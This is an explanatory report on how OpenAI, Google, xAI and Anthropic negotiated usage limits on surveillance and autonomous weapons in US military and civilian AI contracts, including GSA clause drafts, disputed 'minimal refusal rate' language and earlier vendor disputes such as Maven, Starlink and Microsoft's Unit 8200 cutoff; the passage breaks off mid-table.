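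In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement ruled out using the company's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", with no qualification. An unpublished part of the contract may contain such a ban, but the published part does not.

OpenAI also says the government cannot loosen the limits by changing the rules behind them, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines whether a contract can do this. The published wording only partly supports OpenAI. It dates the directive to January 25, 2023 in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. This became a practical question in June, when Trump ordered a revision of the directive. If the new version requires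 less human control, the Pentagon could argue that OpenAI's contract now does too.

The first version of the surveillance terms relied even more heavily on existing law. The Pentagon promised to follow the Fourth Amendment, the surveillance statutes and Executive Order 12333, and not to use the model for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Tech Policy Press pointed out that legal compliance was not a sufficient safeguard, because the Pentagon had insisted on "any lawful purpose", which implied that it considered some domestic mass surveillance legal.

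OpenAI and the Pentagon amended these terms on March 2. Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. A second sentence extends the ban to "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought from companies. The ban is stricter than Anthropic's restriction in one respect, because it would protect a single American as well as a large group.

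Two former officials remained concerned. One, who had worked on military AI at the Pentagon, told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". An agency could search a huge data set for foreign spies and call whatever it learned about Americans incidental.

The other, former Army under secretary Brad Carson, doubted a further promise that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. He reasoned that this would keep the tools out of urgent intelligence work on Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not a neutral critic. But OpenAI said the Pentagon had "affirmed" this promise, and it does not appear in the contract language the company published.

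### OpenAI's technical safeguards

OpenAI relies on technology as much as on contract wording to defend its red lines. It agreed only to cloud deployment, meaning the model runs in a data center, not on an "edge" device such as a computer inside a drone. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, so the contract could not permit one. This argument works well for a drone that has to keep operating after the enemy jams its radio, but it is weaker for a weapon with a reliable data link, and weaker still for software that chooses targets in a data center and sends them to the weapon.

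OpenAI also runs what it calls a safety stack, which includes classifiers, which are programs that check for forbidden uses. It wrote that it keeps "full discretion" over this software and can use it to verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines. If that is accurate, OpenAI can see and stop much more than Anthropic can, since Claude Gov only records risk scores that Anthropic never receives. OpenAI made a similar comparison, writing that other developers had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies.

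This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. Michael feared that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, although the company could not reach a deployed model. OpenAI says it runs filters while the military uses its model, yet it won a contract the same day Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more because OpenAI had accepted the principle of all lawful purposes. The published excerpt of the contract does not mention OpenAI's discretion over the filters, so the full contract may also restrict what they can block.

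The third safeguard is people with security clearances. OpenAI engineers help the government use the system, and safety researchers stay "in the loop". They might notice a misuse that a filter missed, but their clearances would forbid them to disclose classified details, so the public would probably not hear about it.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government breaks the terms, though it does not expect to. The released papers suggest that the classified deal expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. If that agreement is an "other transaction" like Anthropic's, by Tillipman's account OpenAI has only the dispute procedures it negotiated.

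### Google and xAI

Google and the Pentagon also discussed "all lawful uses" of Gemini, Woo reported in *Google and Pentagon Discuss Classified AI Deal as Company Rebuilds Military Ties*. On April 27 Google amended its existing Pentagon contract to allow classified use for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. A source confirmed the agreement to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

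The known details come mainly from the news site The Information. Under the contract, as relayed by CGTN (2026), Gemini is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and "should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control". This wording is weak in two ways. Contract drafters normally write "shall not" to create a duty, so a court could read "should not" as a recommendation. The final phrase may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the Pentagon could profile millions of Americans as long as it supervised the process appropriately.

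The limit on autonomous weapons is broader than it first appears because it covers "target selection", which OpenAI's published terms do not mention. This could affect a platform such as Maven, but people review Maven's suggestions, and the Pentagon would very likely consider that review appropriate oversight.

Google also agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The government may have ordinary reasons to ask, since a filter designed for the public might block an analyst studying a bomb, but the agreement also lets it request changes to the software that limits its own use. The contract gives Google no right to control or veto lawful government decisions. Critics cited in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* said this made the limits largely symbolic. They are mostly right about enforcement, though a written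 statement of purpose may still influence cautious officials and their lawyers.

Google defended the agreement as part of a consensus, saying in a statement quoted by 9to5Google that it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. About 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal, but the company went ahead.

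In February, after an internal ethics review, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, Tom's Hardware noted, citing Bloomberg. A vendor that accepts "any lawful use" can therefore still avoid some work by not competing for it, though Google's withdrawal does not limit how the Pentagon uses Gemini.

Much less is known about xAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Google had followed OpenAI and xAI in allowing classified use for "any lawful purpose". During the Iran war, the blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that xAI and OpenAI had signed but that their models were not yet ready for classified networks. By September, Michael was praising Grok's speed in Maven. xAI may have negotiated limits and kept them private, but nobody outside the deal can rely on them.

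| Vendor | Permitted uses | Named limits | Who can change them | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional surveillance of Americans; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where rules require human control; no high-stakes decisions that require human approval | Both parties by amendment; perhaps the Pentagon alone, by revising its weapons policy | OpenAI, with its filters or by ending the contract |
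| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Both parties by amendment; Google must help adjust filters on request | Google has no veto over lawful operations; other remedies are not public |
| xAI | Any lawful purpose | None publicly known | Not public | Not public |
| Anthropic, before the ban | Military uses allowed by its policy | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic, subject to its contracts | Anthropic and prime contractors, through their contracts |

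### The location records under each contract

OpenAI's original terms would probably have allowed a Pentagon intelligence agency to use a model to profile the owners of a million phones from location records it had bought. The agency could have argued that buying the records was lawful and that its internal approval process kept the monitoring from being "unconstrained". Fortune (2026) reported that legal and policy experts saw a possible gap in the terms for this kind of analysis.

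The March 2 amendment very probably forbids an intelligence agency from using OpenAI's model to build a profile for each phone from purchased data. The contract now mentions commercially acquired data, and an agency that built such profiles deliberately would struggle to call the result unintentional. If the promise about intelligence agencies is binding, the agency could not use the model under the agreement at all. The limit's weak point is its opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", which government lawyers might argue ties the whole limit to existing law, although that reading would leave the added sentence about purchased data with little effect.

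Google's wording is less likely to stop the project. Most people would call a million profiles domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon could argue that having analysts check a sample of 10,000 is appropriate oversight. Google would have no veto if it disagreed. Under the terms reported for xAI, the agency would only need to believe that the profiling was lawful, and Pentagon lawyers have already concluded that buying such data does not require a warrant.

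Anthropic's restriction would forbid the profiles about as clearly as OpenAI's amended terms do. OpenAI says it could detect the violation itself, while Anthropic would have to learn of it from someone else.

### The released contract papers

In September, The Intercept published documents it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, covering the July 2025 prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with later amendments.

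Besides supplying software, all four companies had agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, run simulated exercises with its staff and forecast the risks of future models. In return, they could receive sensitive material, such as briefings on military missions and test data for military tasks. Google would also brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. Her objection is fair if the Pentagon relies only on their forecasts. But developers know things about their next models that nobody else does, so it would be better to keep asking them and add independent testing.

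All four agreements, including Anthropic's, mention refining models for work in "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, thought that such close work cast doubt on the limits the companies claimed. The reference to "autonomous systems" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the term can cover supply trucks and surveillance drones. Amodei had also offered to help with research on autonomous weapons while refusing to let Claude control them. Still, the wording shows that Anthropic was more involved in this area than its public dispute might suggest.

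The set includes one contract for classified use, OpenAI's amendment of February 27. It confirms that OpenAI will place engineers with the military, including in "combatant commands", the headquarters that run operations around the world. It describes their job as helping government staff set up and use the system. This differs in emphasis from OpenAI's public account, which presented the engineers partly as a safeguard, but it does not rule out a safety role.

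The amendment also has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. That section might establish or restrict OpenAI's control over its filters. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but this does not show that those companies have less oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified agreements.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

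A version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003 drew particular attention because it dealt with the model's behavior. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI's deliverables included tested and refined "OpenAI Mission Models", which the contract defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The contract did not give a target rate or name the kinds of request the models should accept.

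This is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, since OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the language. It is disputed whether the company ever agreed. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version, P00003, that day. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received were labeled as drafts.

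OpenAI denies ever having agreed to contract language requiring minimal refusal rates. Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier draft, and added, "We rejected that language, the department agreed to remove it".

The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version. The lawyer promised the correct one but gave no date. A Pentagon official suggested that there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing" and then stopped answering questions.

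Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase did not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI. His statement leaves open whether an earlier signed version contained it, but Evans's broader denial covers earlier signed versions too. The February 27 amendment has the same heading about mission models, but all the text beneath it is redacted. The correct version of P00003 would settle most of these questions, but the government has not released it. OpenAI's account is plausible because companies often strike terms from a customer's draft, but the February 6 signature and the lawyer's first answer count against it.

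Even if OpenAI signed such a promise, that would not show what it delivered. Nobody has published refusal rates for the models it supplies to the military, and the company said in February that it would not provide models with their "guardrails off". A developer could meet a request for few refusals by training a model to answer ordinary questions about weapons but still refuse to plan an attack on civilians. Khlaaf thought the document's wording on refusals probably meant "little or no safeguards", but the document does not say that.

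The request was not unusual either. Anthropic had willingly trained Claude Gov to refuse less, and consumer models refuse many tasks that soldiers need done. The public version of ChatGPT, for example, declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. The serious question is which refusals the military wants removed, and that isn't clear from the contract papers.

The phrase would close a gap in the "any lawful use" clause by requiring the vendor to change its terms and also the model's training.

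### The General Services Administration's first draft

The government tried to close part of the same gap for civilian agencies. On March 6, a week after Trump's ban on Anthropic, GSA released a draft clause for contracts to buy AI, GSAR 552.239-7001. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went further in several ways than the short instruction in Hegseth's January memorandum.

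First, the draft gave the government an irrevocable license to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" as long as the contract lasted. An agency that had bought a chatbot to answer letters from the public could have also used it to search employees' emails for leaks, if that was legal.

Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". But GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain the model or alter its weights (parameters). A vendor would probably have had to remove a filter that enforced its own policy, but it could have left in place any refusals trained into the model. The draft did not specify what would happen if the model then refused a lawful request.

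Finally, the draft provided that "this clause controls" if it conflicted with the contractor's own policies or commercial agreements. The same rule applied to any company that supplied AI through the contractor, and the contractor was responsible for that company's compliance. If a reseller had sold Claude to an agency, the clause would have overridden Anthropic's usage policy, even though Anthropic had not signed the contract.

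The only way to avoid these terms was for an agency and a contractor to agree, when placing a particular order, to revise the paragraph containing the license and the refusal rule. A vendor with a product the agency badly wanted might have kept its restrictions that way, but a smaller company would have had less chance.

### From the June draft to the final clause

Industry objected strongly, and GSA (2026) published a revised draft on June 17, asking for comments because of "the complexity of the issue". The new draft limited the government's license to the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) notes that the draft also dropped the bar on refusals.

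GSA issued the final version of the clause at the end of September, effective October 19. The "any lawful" license very probably did not return. The law firm Wiley's October 13 alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, describes the notable changes in detail but mentions neither the license nor the bar on refusals. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) does not mention them either. Lawyers and reporters who had followed the clause since March would be very unlikely to miss the return of its most sweeping terms.

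The final clause kept the rule on precedence, so it prevails over conflicting vendor policies, terms of service and click-through agreements. The rule has less effect than before, though, because the clause contains less for a vendor's policy to conflict with. If the narrower license from June remains, the agency with the chatbot could not start searching its employees' emails, because that would fall outside the order. If the agency had written the searches into the order, the clause would probably override a vendor policy against monitoring employees. The vendor's main protection would then be to read the order carefully and decline it.

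GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its normal regulations that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rule. Contracting officers could use it immediately and could add it to existing contracts. The clause applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model handles government data. It does not normally apply to models a contractor uses only for its own work.

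Two of the final terms concern changes in a model's behavior. The government can suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. A contractor must report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less accurate. Michael, at the Pentagon, had a different worry, that a vendor would make its model more restrictive. Under GSA's terms, a contractor would have to report a new refusal only if it made the model's performance materially worse.

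### Neutrality rules and refusals

Federal rules on political neutrality could still affect refusals indirectly. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA removed most of that language from the final clause, and Tillipman welcomed the change, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have models prioritize accuracy and objectivity. But the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term the clause apparently does not define.

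A refusal could become part of such a test. If a model declined to help identify people for deportation, officials might disagree about whether that was a safety measure or a political judgment. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that the final wording leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a vendor, though less than earlier drafts did.

The Pentagon issued its own guidance on neutrality on October 20. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that compliance with the White House principles is mandatory but that buyers can adapt the model contract language to each purchase. Under the executive order, developers may not intentionally build "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The guidance as reported mainly covers the documents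 a vendor must supply. It does not apply the executive order's rule to refusals based on a company's values, or require a model to accept every lawful request. A buyer might still try to apply the rule to such refusals, especially after Hegseth's complaints about Anthropic's ideology.

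## Earlier disputes and changes in developers' rules since 2018

Technology companies had restricted or refused work for security agencies several times before the Pentagon began its talks with Anthropic. Those cases differ in who objected and in how much control the vendor kept once the customer was using the product.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, its first major effort to bring tech companies' AI into military use. The Pentagon wanted machine learning software to help analysts interpret images from its 1,100 drones and improve the targeting of strikes against Islamic State. Google won a contract that September through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. The Intercept (2018) wrote that Google had used ECS Federal to conceal its role. Google's executives described the contract as worth only $9 million, although the company expected the work to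 grow to $250 million a year.

After journalists revealed Google's contract in March 2018, employees petitioned chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel it and adopt a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology" (Fortune, 2018). About 4,000 people signed, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), and about a dozen resigned. More than 700 academics supported them in a separate letter. Google replied that the contract was only a test.

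On June 1 the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Google would keep working until the contract ended in March 2019, which gave the Pentagon about nine months to find someone else. This was the simplest form of a seller's freedom to refuse, since Google completed the work it had agreed to do before leaving. The Pentagon did not designate Google a security risk, and in July 2025 it gave the company one of its four large AI awards.

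Google also published its first AI Principles that June, ruling out weapons and other technology meant or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". These limits were narrower than the petition had asked for, and the company said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

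It was unclear whether the Principles would have forbidden Maven. Software that labels a truck in drone footage does not itself injure anyone, and Google could have argued that the software's principal purpose was to save analysts' time. But if an officer then orders a strike on the truck, the label has arguably helped cause any resulting injury quite directly.

The employees changed what Google was willing to do for several years, but they did not stop Maven, which continued without Google. Palantir became the program's best-known supplier, and Claude later ran in Palantir's Maven Smart System. By October 2026, Palantir's technology chief was naming Google among the companies that had replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon.

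### SpaceX and Ukraine's drones

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, came closer than Maven to the failure that Pentagon officials fear, though it is not an AI product. By early 2023, Ukrainian forces were using Starlink to fly drones, find the enemy and direct long-range artillery. Fortune (2023) reported that they had no viable alternative.

On February 8, 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had acted to restrict some of the Ukrainian military's uses of Starlink. She objected mainly to Ukraine using it to control armed drones. She said the contract was meant for humanitarian purposes, such as connecting hospitals, banks and families, according to *SpaceX admits limiting internet access for Ukraine's military*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. She accepted ordinary military communications but not "offensive purposes." "There are things that we can do, and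 have done," she said, without describing them.

The written terms gave Ukraine little warning. According to SpaceNews, Shotwell told reporters that the agreement every Starlink customer signs limits offensive use, but she acknowledged that SpaceX had not thought much about how Ukraine might use the service. The distinction between offensive and other uses is also hard to apply in a war, because one terminal might carry a drone's video, a request for medical supplies and the coordinates for an artillery strike within the same hour. Commanders can't plan around such a limit unless the vendor explains how it works.

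SpaceX did not object to military customers in general. Defense One (2023) cited the company's work for the US military as a reason to doubt Shotwell's claim that Starlink "was never intended to be weaponized". Nobody is reported to have pressed SpaceX to impose the limits, and Shotwell presented them as the company's own decision. Later in 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, so the service was no longer governed only by terms written for ordinary customers.

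The SpaceX case supports the argument that a military should worry about depending on one supplier, whatever the supplier's motives. It is weaker evidence about Claude, because SpaceX operates the network and can change the service while soldiers are using it, but Anthropic can't alter a model already running on a classified system.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had similar control over Azure, its cloud computing service, and used that control against a military customer in 2025. On August 6 the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for Israeli military intelligence, had collected recordings of phone calls through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank and was storing them on Azure.

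Journalists and employees had been pressing Microsoft for months. The Associated Press had published its own investigation in February, and by September about a dozen workers had been fired or arrested after protests, according to an AP report in The New Arab. In May the company had found no evidence that Israel's military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On August 15 Microsoft updated its *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025) to announce a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, assisted by technical consultants. It added that its standard terms of service prohibited the use the *Guardian* had described.

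On September 25, Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" some of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. He wrote that Microsoft was a company that decides what to offer its customers, "not a government or a country". He said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

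Smith wrote that the review had found evidence for parts of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. To protect customers' privacy, the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements and emails, and had not opened any of the ministry's files. Smith thanked the *Guardian* because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get under its privacy commitments.

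A cloud provider can therefore have as much trouble detecting a violation as Anthropic has with Claude Gov. Microsoft could switch off the service, but it acted only after journalists had told it where to look. Most classified projects never leak, yet a vendor that promises not to read its customers' data will often depend on leaks to enforce its terms.

The cutoff probably did not end the surveillance either. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, according to *Guardian* reporting quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. If the plan went ahead, it illustrates Rozenshtein's point that a government can turn to another vendor when one refuses it.

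Still, a commander could find the episode alarming. Microsoft, an American company, disabled part of an allied military's computing during a war, seven weeks after a newspaper story and without looking at the data. No public evidence shows that Israel had asked Microsoft to drop its ban on mass surveillance beforehand, or that Israel punished the company afterward. A foreign customer also has fewer ways to punish a US vendor than the Pentagon, which can threaten the vendor's business with other defense contractors.

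Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June 2026. Its findings matched those of September 2025, and The Decoder noted that nobody had examined the contents of the recordings. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs deals with security agencies, and closer oversight of staff security clearances in some countries outside the United States. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) describes these changes as a tightening of the company's human rights controls for national security customers. Reviewing customers before a sale is sensible for a vendor that can't inspect their accounts afterward.

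Microsoft was less open about its own employees. It reportedly fired the head of its Israeli business in May 2026, and EFF, a digital rights group, complained that the public had to guess whether the investigation was the reason. EFF and four other organizations had written to the company that month asking it to publish the investigation's findings and suspend business tied to serious human rights abuses.

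### Anthropic and US law enforcement

While Microsoft was reviewing its work for Israel, Trump administration officials were complaining about Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance. Contractors working with federal law enforcement had asked to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens, and Anthropic had declined. Two senior officials described the refusals anonymously in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* (Albergotti, 2025). The limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

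The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons and of keeping their wording vague so it could interpret them broadly. One official said the policy amounted to a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. The contractors also had a practical problem, because in some cases Claude was the only leading model cleared for top secret work. Anthropic declined to comment.

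The charge of political bias is hard to reconcile with the date of the rule. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) took effect in June 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and already barred "any official local, state or national law enforcement application". It made exceptions for office work, such as training and accounting, and for analyzing data to find missing people. Anthropic reworded this section in August 2025 to make it clearer, and wrote in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that the new wording "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". Anthropic could still have enforced the rule unevenly, but the officials gave Albergotti no example of an agency it had treated better.

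The complaint that Anthropic's rules were vague is fairer. Albergotti found that Anthropic had not defined "domestic surveillance" for law enforcement. OpenAI prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implied that police could use its models for legally authorized monitoring. An FBI contractor could probably guess which uses OpenAI would accept, but would have had to ask Anthropic.

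Albergotti also argued that ordinary software doesn't come with such conditions. An agency that buys Microsoft Office doesn't have to worry about whether it uses Excel to count weapons or pencils. That reasonably describes what government buyers are used to, but eight days after his article appeared, Microsoft cut off Unit 8200 under terms it applied to cloud customers everywhere. Cloud storage and AI can add much more than a spreadsheet to an agency's power to watch people, so vendors have more reason to attach conditions to them.

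Anthropic did not make the exception. Albergotti predicted that the company's politics could eventually hurt its government business, although the quality of its models was protecting it for the time being. Trump's ban came five months later. The September complaints concerned different agencies from the Pentagon dispute but involved one of the same two limits. They show that some officials were hostile to Anthropic over surveillance before the talks with the Pentagon broke down.

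### What the companies changed in writing

Between January 2024 and February 2025, four leading developers loosened their written limits on military or intelligence work. OpenAI and Google deleted general prohibitions, while Anthropic and Meta kept theirs and made exceptions for governments. None of the four said a buyer had demanded the change, though all but Google named government work they wanted to allow.

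| Company and date | Earlier rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" uses | No using the service "to harm yourself or others"; "develop or use weapons" is an example |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | General bans covering weapons, surveillance, censorship and malicious cyber operations | The same bans, with exceptions for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis" by selected agencies |
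| Meta, November 2024 | No use of Llama for "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | The same ban, with an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors |
| Google, February 2025 | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Work that is consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and whose benefits substantially outweigh its risks |

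On January 10, 2024, OpenAI rewrote its whole policy page and removed its military ban without announcing the removal. It said it wanted the rules to be "clearer" and "more readable". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) drew attention to the missing words. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said that a principle such as "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp. He added that the company still prohibited anyone, including the military, from using its technology to develop weapons or injure people.

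Felix later explained the change more specifically, saying that OpenAI wanted to take on some national security work and was already developing cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to a fuller statement in Verdict, the tools were meant to protect open source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed this. A Pentagon agency was therefore working with OpenAI before the company removed a rule that might have forbidden the work, which is evidence that the buyer was interested but not that it demanded the change.

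Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that OpenAI's old wording was a clear prohibition, while the new wording emphasized "flexibility and compliance with the law". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, thought a ban on weapons alone would still let OpenAI support military operations in other ways. Two years later, OpenAI signed a classified contract, moving in the direction both had anticipated.

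Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US defense and national security agencies and their contractors could now use Llama, Meta's family of models that anyone can download. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) gave patriotic and commercial reasons: Meta wanted to contribute to the security and prosperity of the United States and its allies, and to make American open models the world's standard before Chinese ones were.

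Clegg did not mention any request from an agency, but some contractors had started work before his announcement. Lockheed Martin had built Llama into its AI system, and Scale AI was adapting Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. The adapted version was called Defense Llama, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*.

Startup Daily pointed out that the announcement also came three days after Reuters reported that China had reworked Llama for military use. Meta's license forbade that use, but the company could not recall a model people had already downloaded. The ban therefore mainly restrained customers who cared about complying with the license, such as American defense contractors, and did little to stop a foreign military. This gave Meta a reason to make the exception even if no one at the Pentagon had asked for it.

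The exception reportedly also covered Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and Meta extended access to more allies in September 2025. Meta again argued in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) that wide adoption of Llama would help preserve American and allied leadership in AI. Everyone else remained under the general ban, which Meta repeated in its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025).

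Google's change was the most complete reversal, because it withdrew the promise the company had made after Maven. Under the 2018 Principles, Google would weigh benefits against risks if a technology was likely to cause overall harm, but it would not build weapons or abusive surveillance tools at all. The 2025 version kept the weighing of benefits and risks but dropped the bans, so Google could now approve a weapons project if it thought the benefits were large enough and the project complied with international law.

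In Google's *Responsible AI*, executives wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology since 2018 and that governments and international bodies had published frameworks for it. They also cited a global competition for AI leadership and said democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together on AI that "supports national security". These are reasons to do more military work, but they don't explain why a flat ban on weapons that injure people had become unsuitable, and the post did not mention the ban.

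An AFP report in Fortune (2025) noted that Google made the change a few weeks after Pichai attended Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests that Google may have wanted to please the new administration. It could equally have wanted to compete for contracts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already changed their rules to allow. Google could have had either motive without a buyer demanding the change, and no public document contains such a demand.

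### Anthropic's exceptions, 2024 and 2025

Anthropic made its first exceptions in its 2024 policy, which allowed it to sign contracts that "tailor use restrictions" to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judged the safeguards adequate. The same month, it announced that selected agencies could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, for example to fight human trafficking, expose covert influence campaigns, and warn of possible military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it.

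These exceptions were narrow. The bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations still applied to the agencies. Anthropic also limited the exceptions to models in a lower risk category under its own safety policy. It wrote that it had considered the needs of government users but didn't name any agency that had asked for different terms.

The company later went much further. On October 9, 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Anthropic planned to let the Pentagon and similar customers use Claude Gov to conduct cyber operations with a person involved, whereas previously they could use it only for tasks such as analyzing cyber threats. Claude would also recommend responses to foreign intelligence as well as analyze it, and would produce war games and training materials. Customers would get test environments for trying out future uses.

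A source familiar with the plan told Axios that Anthropic had been considering the changes for months because AI models had become more capable and reliable. That is consistent with Amodei's argument that limits should depend partly on what a model can do safely. But the Pentagon began asking for "all lawful uses" that fall, and federal officials had aired their complaints about surveillance three weeks before the report. This is the only one of these policy changes that coincided with a documented demand from a buyer. Judging by the source's account, though, Anthropic had started planning it earlier, and none of the four expansions involved domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

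## Whether buying power has made developers less cautious

Developers loosened their rules on military work in the same years that the Pentagon became a more important customer. The timing doesn't prove that the customer caused the change, and "less cautious" can mean several things. A developer might permit more in its published policy, or keep the policy and drop a limit in one contract. It might train a model to refuse less, or give up its ability to monitor customers. It might also take fewer precautions with the models it sells to the public.

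A developer can keep strict contract limits while loosening other safeguards. Anthropic kept two contract limits that its rivals softened or never had, but it supplied the military with a model that refuses less than the public one, and it cannot see the prompts that model receives.

A vendor can also drop a precaution without making military AI more dangerous, if the Pentagon's own testers, lawyers and commanders do the same job at least as well. Toh and Mullins quote Michael as saying that military rules do not belong "in the hands of one private company." If he is right, a developer that relaxes its limits has only stopped duplicating the government's work. Whether the government's money or threats made the developer relax them is a separate question.

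### What Anthropic stood to lose

A buyer has more leverage when the vendor needs the sale. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $25 million a quarter. That was nearly 2 percent of the company's $1.4 billion revenue in the quarter when it signed. A year later, quarterly revenue had reached $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), so $25 million was only about 0.15 percent of revenue.

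The government's wider measures put far more money at risk. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, told the California court in March that the company could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone. He put the possible loss across the whole business at "multiple billions of dollars", as quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

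Rao gave no exact figures, so the table assumes $500 million for the first loss and $3 billion for the second. It compares both with Anthropic's annualized sales at the end of 2025, reported as $9 billion in Daily Tribune's *Anthropic hits $30B run rate* (2026), and with its actual revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. That total adds the first-quarter figure in *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, to revenue for the next two quarters.

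| Possible loss in 2026 | Assumed amount | Share of the annual sales rate at the end of 2025 | Share of revenue, January to September 2026 |
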